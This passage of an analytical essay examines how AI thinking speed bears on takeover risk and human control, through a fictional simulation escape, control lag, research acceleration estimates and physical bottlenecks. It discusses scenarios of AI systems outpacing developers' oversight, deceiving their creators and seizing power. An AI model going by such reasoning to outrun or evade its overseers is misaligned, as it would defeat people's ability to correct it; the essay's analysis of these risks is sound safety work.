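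Computer scientists have a more exact way of putting this, which Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, applies to the speed of computing in general. Any job involves some total number of steps, $T$, and a critical path of $C$ steps, the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. If $n$ workers each complete $s$ steps an hour, the job takes at least

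$$\max\left(\frac{C}{s},\ \frac{T}{ns}\right)$$

hours. Adding up a million numbers has a short critical path. With enough processors it takes about 20 rounds, because each round adds the numbers in pairs and halves how many are left. Predicting the paths of three planets that pull on one another has a long critical path, because their next positions depend on their present ones. Extra workers reduce only the second term, while extra speed reduces both.

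A takeover plan probably requires a long series of steps that must happen in order, since each move depends on how people responded to the last one. People take many of these steps at their own pace, so faster thought shortens only the steps that the AI takes.

### Humans as the fast side

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes humans, rather than AI, the faster thinkers. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one about every second. People soon suspect a message. After a month and a half they have about 4 million bits, which make up a single picture. The next picture comes ten years later, and the third ten years after that. Physicists use the intervals to work out the laws of a universe with two extra dimensions, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see. Over the following millennia, people discover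 that the pictures show rather unintelligent creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word "rock". They become fairly certain that their universe is a simulation on these creatures' computers.

The humans decide to get out without letting the aliens notice how clever humans are. A million years pass before the aliens show them how to reply. Most of humanity lies frozen while a crew of nine geniuses keeps watch, with replacements born as needed. The crews study the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and work out their biochemistry. Finally they trick someone into mixing vials that arrived in the mail, which produces the first of several generations of microscopic machines. All this takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens.

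Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein used data very inefficiently, and that a superintelligence might guess general relativity from three frames of a falling apple. That is a claim about the quality of thought, but his story supports it with speed, by giving merely bright people ten years to study each frame. The story illustrates Bostrom's idea that enough thinking time can make up for a lack of genius.

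However, the story depends on a speed advantage of about 60 billion times, enough to fit half a billion years of thought into three days. Within Amodei's range, three days would give an AI between one and ten months. That is plenty of time to plan a fraud or a coup, but people have needed far longer to understand their own biochemistry, let alone somebody else's.

Critics of the story also point out that its humans have a whole universe to compute and experiment in, while an AI system has only the chips and equipment that people give it. And the aliens have apparently never dealt with anyone like us, whereas a developer will have seen many weaker AI systems first, and probably caught some of them misbehaving. Defenders reply that the story conveys what facing vastly more capable minds would be like and shouldn't be read as a forecast. That seems fair. The story makes a good case that extreme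 speed would be overwhelming, but a much weaker case that a tenfold speedup would be. Even in the story, learning the aliens' psychology and getting onto their network takes only about 35 alien minutes. The later steps, including the laboratory work and the machines, take up most of the three days.

### Where the figure of 10 million comes from

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes the point much more briefly. Over about 12 years of explaining the risk, he found that people ask for a story of how AI goes wrong, think of a way to prevent that particular story, and then stop worrying. So he now begins with a slow-motion film of a railway station, in which the people barely move. He tells viewers that transistors can fire about 10 million times as fast as brain cells, then asks them to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world act at that speed, and so have 10 million years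 of their own, while people stand around like plants. Critch tried the argument on about 30 people, showing half of them the film. He reports that all of them became more thoughtful, and that those who watched the film spent considerably longer thinking of ways things could go wrong.

This suggests that the film is persuasive, but the figure of 10 million is a poor measure of how fast AI thinks. It comes from dividing the clock rate of a computer chip, about 1 GHz or a billion ticks a second, by the rate at which a busy neuron fires, about 100 times a second:

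$$\frac{10^{9}}{10^{2}} = 10^{7}$$

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains the mistake using the A100, the Nvidia chip before the H100. One clock tick is too short for any useful piece of thinking. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds, or about 140,000 ticks. A typical large model has to do about 200 of these in sequence to produce one token, which takes 20 milliseconds, a rate of 50 tokens a second.

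So one token takes about 28 million ticks, or 20 milliseconds. A neuron firing 100 times a second fires twice in that time. Comparing a chip's tick rate with a neuron's firing rate therefore leaves out nearly everything that happens between a tick or a firing and a thought. Erdil's top speeds for H100 chips are only two to four times higher than this rate of 50 tokens a second.

The speed advantage also depends heavily on the task. Computers multiply long numbers more than 10 billion times as fast as people do, but a language model producing 50 tokens a second writes only about 20 times as fast as a quick typist.

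Better hardware might bring back the larger figure. In the discussion below the same article, an engineer who works on AI chips estimates that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in a model could run it about a million times faster than the brain works. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, this would take some 310,000 times the silicon area of an H100. Another participant doubts that signals could cross so much silicon quickly enough. The engineer doesn't expect anyone to build it, because slower shared chips do far more work for the money. Sandberg calculates that today's transistors switch about 100,000 times more slowly than the physical limit for ordinary matter. Much faster AI is therefore physically possible, but we can't infer much from that about the AI people will build soon.

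Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a more cautious version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow 1,000 transistor operations for each firing of a neuron, which reduces the advantage from 10 million to 10,000. The lower figure still describes what hardware might do with the right software, and it is at least 100 times higher than Amodei's range.

| Speed relative to people | Where the figure comes from | Thinking time in one day | Thinking time in one year |
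|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bottom of Amodei's range | 10 days | 10 years |
| 100 | Top of Amodei's range | 100 days | A century |
| 10,000 | Bostrom's emulation; Yudkowsky and Soares | 27 years | 10,000 years |
| 10 million | Critch | 27,000 years | 10 million years |
| 60 billion | *That Alien Message* | About 170 million years | 60 billion years |

Critch's film shows a more realistic speed difference than his figure of 10 million. Someone calculated from its frame rate that it slows the scene down about 26 times, which is well inside Amodei's range. The people in it still look almost frozen, so the argument doesn't really depend on the higher figure.

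If AI thought 100 times faster than people, a conflict between the two would be like one in which people had fewer than four days a year to think. Speed would also help in ordinary conversation. During a two-second pause, the AI would have more than three minutes to consider several replies and check a fact, and the other person would notice only that it never seemed to say anything careless.

### Keeping up with a fast system

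Sandberg argues that speed is dangerous when a system gets faster and whoever is meant to control it doesn't, because control can then fail quite suddenly. If everything got faster at the same rate, nobody would notice. Someone who reacts too slowly while steering a boat turns too far each time, and the boat swings from side to side. With enough delay, steering is worse than leaving the wheel alone. Empires had the same problem, since a capital could hold a distant province only if its army could get there before rebels had time to raise one.

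Suppose an AI developer needs two weeks to notice that a model is misbehaving, investigate and decide what to do. In that time, a model running at human speed gets two weeks of thinking, one at ten times human speed gets nearly five months, and one at 100 times gets nearly four years. Organizations are also slower than the people in them. Grace gives the example of a shop, where an employee can stop a thief immediately, but only because the company spent months or years working out procedures and incentives beforehand. A government facing something new has no such procedures, so the speed gap between it and an AI may be much bigger than the gap between an AI and a single person.

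Slowing AI to human speed would not let legislatures keep up, because they already take years to respond to people who think no faster than legislators. It would help most where people can respond in minutes or hours, for instance by switching off a server.

Sandberg's examples suggest that extra speed often matters most when it crosses a threshold. Computers became fast enough to plan a car journey in the 1990s, but they couldn't drive the car until the mid-2000s, when they could make decisions within seconds. After that, extra speed mostly made them drive better. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just about enough time for leaders to talk by phone, but only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Going from human speed to ten times human speed could therefore matter more than going from ten to 100 times, if the first change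 is what leaves people too little time to intervene.

People can partly make up for thinking more slowly than AI systems by preparing responses to events that move too fast for careful discussion. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. But a circuit breaker may not stop events its designers didn't foresee. People could also close the gap in speed by using fast AI systems to monitor other fast AI systems, but they would then have to trust the monitors.

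A less obvious danger is that people may give up control voluntarily. The slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, so someone running fast systems has a reason to let them deal mainly with each other and to consult people as seldom as possible. Drone pilots already have this problem, because the person morally responsible for a strike is also the slowest part of the system. AI that thought at human speed would greatly weaken this incentive, since consulting a person would delay it far less.

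### The three companies

Speed could also matter if fast AI systems can do AI research, because more capable systems would then arrive sooner and everyone else would have less time to prepare. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the size of this effect by asking what would happen if researchers were slower, then using the answer to infer what would happen if they were faster. Their thought experiment compares three companies, one of which has 200,000 fast AI researchers.

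| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | All among the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp's researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years in one calendar year. The chip counts look strange because every company gets the same total amount of computing, 10 million chips running for a year, spread over the time its researchers experience. AutomatedCorp has 10 million chips, but to its researchers the chips seem to run at a fiftieth of their actual speed.

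Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's week of progress in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, which would mean it gets at least ten times as much done with the same amount of computing. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp brings a similar increase in speed and a much larger increase in the number of researchers, so they expect at least another tenfold improvement. Their best guess is 20-fold, which would mean about 20 years of ordinary progress in AI algorithms within one year. One reader who accepted the reasoning thought tenfold more likely, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might make the same 20 discoveries 50 times.

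The argument relies on symmetry. If slowing researchers down would do a lot of harm, speeding them up should do a lot of good. Greenblatt and Lifland defend this by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose best researchers are as good as our average ones. The aliens could set up the same three companies, treating their own pace as normal. If they decided that faster researchers would be of little use, they would be wrong, as our own progress shows. We could be in the same position relative to something faster. To believe otherwise, we would need evidence that the benefits of speed run out at roughly the human pace.

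Symmetry fails in some ordinary cases. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat, but one with 100 times the usual water gains very little, because land is limited. AI research might likewise need thinkers and chips in roughly their present proportions. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this, because research kept advancing at every stage as the computing it used grew more than 10-million-fold in the 12 years or so after AlexNet, the image recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012.

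A critic of the thought experiment replied that this growth was gradual and researchers adapted to it as it happened. SlowCorp's researchers get no chance to adapt. They suddenly have 625,000 chips each and only a week to use them, which is less time than the largest training runs take, so SlowCorp would probably achieve almost nothing. But if AI research had developed under those conditions from the start, researchers would have found ways to finish a training run in a day and to automate most of the choices that people now make. A SlowCorp with that history would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the critic found it very hard to say by how much.

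The critic argued that SlowCorp has two problems: a shortage of labor, which AutomatedCorp would not have, and a mismatch between its resources and its methods, which AutomatedCorp would share. AutomatedCorp's mismatch is worse, because the number of chips per researcher falls by a factor of 250 from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and by a factor of 2,500 from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. The critic still expected AutomatedCorp to cope, because its researchers would have so much time to develop better methods. The objection therefore removes most of the support for the tenfold figure, but it doesn't show that the real speed-up would be small.

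### Faster workers or more of them

AutomatedCorp is faster, larger and more talented than NormalCorp, so the 20-fold estimate doesn't show what speed contributes. For that we need to know how much less useful each additional worker is. If $n$ is the number of workers, $s$ is their speed and $\lambda$ is an exponent below one that stands for the losses from working in parallel, then

$$\text{effective labor} = s \times n^{\lambda}$$

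With an exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers speeds up the work by a factor of $50^{0.4}$, or about five, while making each worker 50 times as fast speeds it up by the full factor of 50. Greenblatt says 0.4 is about the harshest penalty he has come across, and believes it comes from studies of software engineering.

The same formula shows how many more workers it would take to make up for slower thought. At an exponent of 0.4, a company would need nearly 18,000 times as many workers to match a 50-fold increase in speed. At 0.7, the milder value that Greenblatt and Lifland use for smaller staffs, it would need about 270 times as many. If Amodei's geniuses lost even a tenfold speed advantage, ten times as many copies would restore their total output, but restoring their ability to do research would take between 27 and 316 times as many. By these estimates, running AI at human speed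 would weaken it much more in science and engineering than the drop in its total output suggests.

That conclusion depends on the exponent being below one, whereas the historical estimates that Chan and colleagues used put it above one on average.

The history of science offers some rough evidence for a heavy penalty. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter who had counted significant advances in four published lists found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. He blamed the way science is organized, saying that scientists can't read most of what their colleagues write and tend to cite people who are already famous. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. One, who had worked on graphene,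 a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment in the field had to be far more complicated than the last.

Fast minds would benefit in either case, but not equally. If the trouble is that nobody can keep up with the literature, a few thousand fast researchers who read everything would largely avoid it, while millions of slow ones would make it worse. If the remaining problems are harder, fast researchers face the same difficulties as everyone else but get through them sooner. We can't tell from the lists which explanation is right, because they record what later generations considered important and may have room for only a limited number of names from each period.

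### Does risk build up by the calendar?

Speed could raise the danger even if it made AI no better at anything, because it would give AI systems more time to turn against people. This argument comes from a 2016 disagreement between two economists. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by brain emulations, or "ems", which think much faster than people. Hanson hopes that ordinary humans would live comfortably off their investments, like retirees. If ems shared laws, banks and governments with humans and had many personal ties to them, ems would have reasons not to rob or kill humans.

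His colleague Bryan Caplan reviewed the book for Econlib (2016). Caplan thinks people would remain in charge of AI systems with robot-like minds, but he is worried about ems with human-like minds, because they live through years in a single day. Suppose each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. If $g$ generations pass in one human year, the chance that at least one of them does it is

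$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{g}$$

For 100 generations this comes to 39%, which Caplan rounds to 40%. A hundred generations of 25 years is 2,500 years, so he is assuming about 2,500 times human speed.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had never meant to be so reassuring, and that he had offered a reasonable hope rather than told people not to worry. He expects the age of em to last only a year or two by the human calendar, and says he can predict little about what comes after it. He did not dispute the arithmetic. Caplan pressed him again on Econlib, saying that the argument implied people would probably be wiped out within a year and asking what was wrong with it. That overstates Caplan's own figures, which give a 39% chance after one year and 63% after two, and people can lose everything they own without dying.

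The result depends heavily on speed. If we keep Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation and assume a generation lasts 25 years, AI at 100 times human speed goes through four generations a year, so the yearly risk is 2%. At ten times human speed the yearly risk is 0.2%, and at human speed it is 0.02%. Over a decade, the risk is 18% at 100 times human speed and 0.2% at human speed. If Caplan's reasoning is right, slowing AI down greatly reduces the risk, even if its goals stay the same.

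One weakness is that Caplan treats the risk in each generation as independent. Much of the uncertainty may be about what ems are like. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they would never revolt, and a 10% chance that they are a kind with a 5% chance of revolting in each generation. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5%. But the total after 100 generations is just under 10%, and it can never exceed 10%, however fast ems think. A long peace would also be good evidence that they were the peaceful kind.

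Whether the risk grows with thinking time or calendar time probably depends on its source. A mind whose values change through experience, or that has to search for a workable plan, will change or search more in a year if it thinks faster. Sandberg similarly argues that whether a person or organization stays recognizably the same depends on how much it changes, not how long the change takes. But an AI waiting for a war, a disputed election or a careless administrator has to wait as many years as anyone else, although its speed would help it use the opportunity.

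AI systems don't have generations in Hanson's sense, either. Developers replace them with newly trained models, and each new model is another chance for training to go wrong. That risk depends on how often developers release models. Releases are calendar months apart, although faster AI research would shorten the intervals. For all these reasons, at least some of the risk doesn't increase with the AI's speed of thought, and Caplan's calculation looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate.

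If danger instead grew with the total amount of thinking that AI systems do, slowing each copy down would help only if nobody ran more copies to make up for it. A million copies at human speed would be as likely to turn on people in a year as 10,000 copies at 100 times that speed. In Caplan's version, adding copies wouldn't offset the slowdown, because a larger population doesn't get through its generations any faster.

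Faster progress reduces some dangers. Bostrom distinguishes the risk of remaining in a dangerous situation, such as a world with thousands of nuclear weapons, from the risk of a dangerous change, such as building superintelligence. Rapid progress shortens the time people spend in the dangerous situation but leaves them less time to prepare for the change. In Hanson's future, people would have only a year or two to prepare for whatever follows the age of em, while the ems would have had thousands of subjective years to think about it.

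## The view that the physical world sets the pace

Some people think that faster thought would speed up events far less than proportionally, because most projects involve waiting for things that thinking can't hurry. To a mind that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, both the people and the trains in Critch's railway film would barely seem to move. If that mind sent a parcel by train, the parcel would take as long as anyone else's, and the wait would seem 100 times longer. If they are right, slowing AI to human speed would also remove less of the danger than a hundredfold difference suggests.

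### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei is among those who doubt that the world would change as fast as AI thinks. He rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform everything within days and the idea that it would add very little. To find a position in between, he borrows the economic concept of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of something helps when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and over what period. He then lists five factors that limit how much it helps.

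The first is the *speed of the outside world*. Cells grow at their own rate, so experiments on them can take days or weeks, while those on animals take months and those on people take years. Each experiment often builds on the last, so the delays add up. Amodei thinks a project like developing a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence could not reduce.

The second is the *need for data*. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei suspects that superintelligent physicists would do little better, except perhaps by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.

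The third factor is *intrinsic complexity*. In a chaotic system, such as three planets pulling on one another, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting positions 1,000 times more accurately extends a forecast by only ten days.

The fourth factor is *constraints from humans*. The law requires clinical trials for new drugs, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei believes regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.

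The last is *physical laws*. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable. Fast minds would notice the light-speed delay even on Earth. A signal needs at least 37 milliseconds to get from London to New York and back. To a mind running at 100 times human speed, that would seem like nearly four seconds, which is longer than the delay people notice when they talk to someone on the Moon.

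Human constraints differ from the other four when assessing danger, because they mainly limit those who respect them. Amodei includes them partly because well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or hurt people. An AI system trying to seize power, or working for a terrorist, would ignore requirements such as clinical trials.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that a shortage of good ideas often delays these discoveries. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

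He doesn't expect a hundredfold acceleration, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. Both would be at least 100 times the usual rate, so his doubt is about the short timeframe. Thousands of projects can run experiments at the same time, but no project can finish before its own experiments do.

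This forecast depends less on speed than it might seem. Amodei expects ten times as many discoveries mainly because there would be many more talented, creative researchers, which would be true even if the AI geniuses thought at human speed.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. It is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction $p$ of the original time goes on the part that speeds up, and that part becomes $s$ times faster, then

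$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for a delivery. A mind ten times as fast does the thinking in 0.9 weeks but still waits a week, so it finishes in 1.9 weeks, a 5.3-fold speedup. A mind 100 times as fast finishes in 1.09 weeks, a 9.2-fold speedup. No mind can speed up the project more than tenfold, because the delivery always takes a week. If thinking took up only half of the original ten weeks, the most any mind could do is halve the project's length.

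| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up from thinking 10 times faster | Speed-up from thinking 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Unless a task is almost all thinking, it makes little difference whether AI thinks at the bottom or the top speed in Amodei's range. A conquest would be near the top of the table. Suppose Cortés spent a tenth of his two years in Mexico deliberating, and the rest marching, fighting, building ships and waiting for messengers. Thinking 100 times as fast would have saved him about ten weeks.

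Amdahl's law probably understates how much faster thinking would have helped Cortés, because it assumes that a faster mind does the same things in the same order. Extra thinking time can also lead to a better plan, one that involves less waiting. The uprising that drove the Spanish out of Tenochtitlán began after Cortés's deputy ordered a massacre there while Cortés was away. With months to think about each day's events, Cortés might have left someone more cautious in charge and avoided the year he spent retaking the city.

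The law also doesn't specify how large $p$ is, and much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of it. Greenblatt and Lifland's three companies, for instance, are an attempt to find out how much of AI research is thinking and how much is waiting for chips.

### Why bodies tie speed down

Moving a body faster to keep up with a fast mind also takes disproportionately more energy. An object of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, so moving the same mass 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy. A 4-kilogram arm reaching for a cup at 2 meters per second has 8 joules of kinetic energy. At 200 meters per second it would have 80,000 joules, about as much as a 1,500-kilogram car at 37 kilometers an hour. The motors would have to supply all that energy in a hundredth of the usual time, then absorb it before the hand reached the cup.

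Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, argues that fast minds suit small bodies. The size of body that a mind can naturally control shrinks in proportion to the mind's speed, so a mind 1,000 times as fast as ours would suit a body a millimeter or two tall. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he gives the reason that small movable parts of the human body naturally vibrate with periods of a fraction of a second, which is about as long as our reaction times. Quicker reactions would sometimes help, but they would take too many resources.

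For parts with the same shape and material, the period of vibration is proportional to length, so a body a tenth as tall suits a brain ten times as fast. Shrinking the body also solves the energy problem, because a limb that is a tenth as long and swings in a tenth of the time moves at the same speed in meters per second and needs no extra energy per gram.

| Speed of thought | Height of matching body | Weight | About the size of |
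|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.7 meters | 70 kilograms | A person |
| 10 times human | 17 centimeters | 70 grams | A starling |
| 100 times human | 17 millimeters | 0.07 grams | A honeybee |
| 1,000 times human | 1.7 millimeters | 0.00007 grams | A very small ant |

Animals roughly fit this pattern. According to Scientific American's *Small Animals Live in a Slow-Motion World*, the species that perceive time in the finest detail tend to be smaller and have faster metabolisms. But a robot the size of a honeybee can't turn a door handle or fire a rifle, and Hanson notes that wind would seem stronger to it.

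In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, a critic objected that engineers might find it easier to make a normal-sized body faster, or that a fast boss could stay disembodied and send emails. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that the relation between mind speed and body size is basic physics and applies only to minds that want natural control of a body. Both objections are reasonable, but moving a normal-sized body faster takes more energy, and the boss who sends emails no longer has a body to control.

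A mind in a human-sized body can therefore think as fast as its chips allow, but has to act at roughly human pace. It would still have some advantage over a person, because it could plan each movement for what seemed like minutes and would seldom stumble or drop anything. It is less clear whether anyone would pay for this. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulated mind to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a mind running at 100 times human speed would cost about 100 times as much as one running at human speed, even though the robot's arms mostly couldn't keep up with it. If the same is true of AI, most robots that do ordinary physical work might think at something like human speed because it is cheaper. The main exception would be a fast mind that divided its time among many bodies.

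Hanson also thinks that faster minds alone would add little to economic growth. He forecasts an economy that doubles every few weeks, but he bases that figure on historical trends and on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods.

### AI as normal technology

Fast AI would also have to wait for people and institutions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades to have its full effect. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, so rapid progress inside AI companies doesn't imply rapid change outside them.

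Narayanan presents this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes four stages between an invention and its effects on society, each slowed by something different.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and have to consider safety |
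| Adaptation | Software made for a single user | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

The last stage is often the slowest. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners reorganized buildings and work around it. Air traffic controllers still rely on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although it is widely known to be expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that better AI would not remove such obstacles, even if it could improve its own design, because the obstacles lie outside the AI. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does become able to improve itself.

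*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users set the pace and that Kapoor and Narayanan look mainly at the most cautious. A hospital may take months to buy a tool for predicting sepsis, but its doctors can ask ChatGPT about a patient right away. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that most such uses, like transcribing notes or getting a second opinion, are sensible and don't mean that doctors are handing over their decisions.

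In the group's takeover scenario, only AI companies, governments and armed forces have to adopt AI quickly. The AI companies matter most, and they already use their newest models and face little regulation. Fast adoption at these companies could produce much more capable AI while most of the economy has hardly changed.

Slow adoption protects people's jobs better than it protects them from attack. In a May 2026 article in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change how they work. Their argument about misuse relies instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on making society more resilient. Slow adoption could make things worse if hospitals and power companies take years to install defenses against attacks that criminals can launch immediately. It would, however, delay a takeover in which AI systems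 earn people's trust and gradually accumulate responsibilities, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

### Whether skill needs practice

The physical world might limit how skilled AI becomes, as well as how quickly it can act. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems get good at what they practice, and that most things have to be practiced in the real world, at its pace. Programming is an exception because the code that programmers publish is the work itself. For most other jobs, the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps of the work. Reed compares training on such material to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Even a system that learned more from each example would have none to learn from for skills like winning knife fights or negotiating with armed groups, because there is no public archive of people doing these things.

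Reed also doubts that AI could make up for this with simulations, because AI researchers shut inside a data center would have trouble telling whether a simulated skill worked in reality. On one well-known test of programming, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a product that no one has offered them yet.

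Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game that lasts about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, and his plans are usually useless within five minutes. If the same were true of AI, a fast mind that spent weeks rehearsing a negotiation would mostly be rehearsing against its own guesses. Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors partly supports this, since he credits much of their success to experience from earlier conquests. But a fast mind, unlike Reed during a game, would also have more time to think once its plan failed.

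AI Futures Project replies that the amount of practice a skill needs isn't fixed. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the last. But the group notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours. It concludes that AI has been inefficient at learning from data, and sees no reason why it should stay that way.

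The comparison makes teenagers look like slightly faster learners than they are, because they have already spent 16 years watching how objects and people move. Twenty hours of driving also take 20 hours however fast the driver thinks. To a driver thinking at 100 times human speed, they would seem like 83 days, which would leave plenty of time to reflect on each mistake but provide no more traffic to learn from.

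Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) gives the most detailed reply to arguments like Reed's. It agrees that today's methods need far too much data to learn every job quickly, but it expects AI that does AI research to invent methods that learn at least as efficiently as people do.

These methods would come from work on virtual tasks, so they might not succeed on real ones. Forethought distinguishes a trained system from the method that trained it. A system trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a method for learning games through self-play, can master both. Human learning evolved on the savanna but also works for string theory. Developers could also test new methods on a few real tasks while developing them.

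Reed uses evolution to argue the opposite, saying it produced good learners by exposing them to a wide range of real problems, which a data center lacks. Forethought replies that evolution was not directed at preparing anyone for mathematics, while developers would deliberately look for methods that transfer. The underlying disagreement is whether virtual tasks are varied enough, which researchers can partly test. Forethought suggests developing a method on code and mathematics, then seeing how well it learns a video game or an obscure government computer system.

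Forethought thinks AI could learn most jobs quickly if it had an efficient learning method. If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience per job to learn from. Companies might refuse to share their data, but Forethought expects many to agree if the resulting AI works only for them. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

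Experience collected in four-month pieces, even if it adds up to 300 years, would teach AI how people handle a typical week but would not show anyone both starting a five-year project and living with the results. AI also couldn't learn to overthrow governments by observing a thousand people at work, because there aren't a thousand people with that job. It would have to learn from history books, or from smaller attempts that might expose it.

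Forethought does expect data problems to slow the intelligence explosion itself. Once AI outperforms the best people, developers can't improve it by training it to copy experts, so AI has to produce better examples itself. AI will also invent techniques that no textbook or blog post explains, so at first it may understand them less well than the human inventions covered in its training data.

These problems would make each step slower without necessarily stopping progress from accelerating. In the model that Chan and colleagues used, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together with it add up to

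$$\frac{4}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17\ \text{months}$$

If every doubling takes 50% longer, the total rises to 25 months, but each doubling is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time. It is more worried about a shortage of computing power, which it thinks could plausibly prevent the explosion altogether. Some improvements work better in models trained with more computing power.

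### Getting around the delays

Amodei expects the five limits to be strongest at first and to weaken as AI finds ways around them. The most obvious way is to run experiments in parallel. If a test takes a week, testing 1,000 materials one after another takes 19 years, while testing them all at once takes a week but requires many laboratories. This works only when no test depends on the results of another.

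When each round of tests builds on the last, faster thinking could still reduce the number of rounds. Suppose a team needs 20 rounds, each with a week of testing and three weeks of analysis, for a total of 80 weeks. AI that thought 100 times as fast would need just under 21 weeks, about a quarter of the time, which is close to the limit under Amdahl's law. But it could also do ten times as much thinking after each round, which would take about two days. If that extra thinking reduced the number of rounds to five, the project would take six and a half weeks. That is 12 times as fast as the original team, although Amdahl's law seemed to limit the speedup to a factor of four. People could do the same extra thinking, but each round would then take them more than seven months.

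Simulation can replace some tests, but only where someone understands the system well enough to write down its rules. Amodei thinks better experiments on animals and cells, or even simulations, might predict a drug's effects on people well enough that fewer rounds of clinical trials would be needed. Researchers would still need real experiments to build and check the simulations.

AI could also avoid waiting for people by replacing them. One reader of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong estimated that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with relying on human hands. Another reader doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable, since AI might put more thought into each one than our whole civilization has put into any subject. That is a fair reason not to treat the limits as permanent, but it doesn't show how soon AI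 would overcome them. Somebody first has to build the robots that would replace laboratory workers, at the speed of today's factories.

Delays would therefore slow some dangers much more than others. Breaking into a computer network is mostly thinking, and the software on the other end usually responds in a fraction of a second, so a fast AI would keep much of its advantage. Most of the work in building an army of robots is mining, manufacturing and transport, so thinking 100 times as fast might at first save only a few months.

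## What today's systems show about the effect of speed

If physical delays limit what fast AI can do, speed should matter most in work that involves the least waiting. Share trading involves almost none, breaking into computer networks a little more, AI research more still because experiments take time to run, and laboratory science the most. People already use fast automated systems for all four, so we can look at how much sooner the work gets done.

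### How fast models write and how fast they finish

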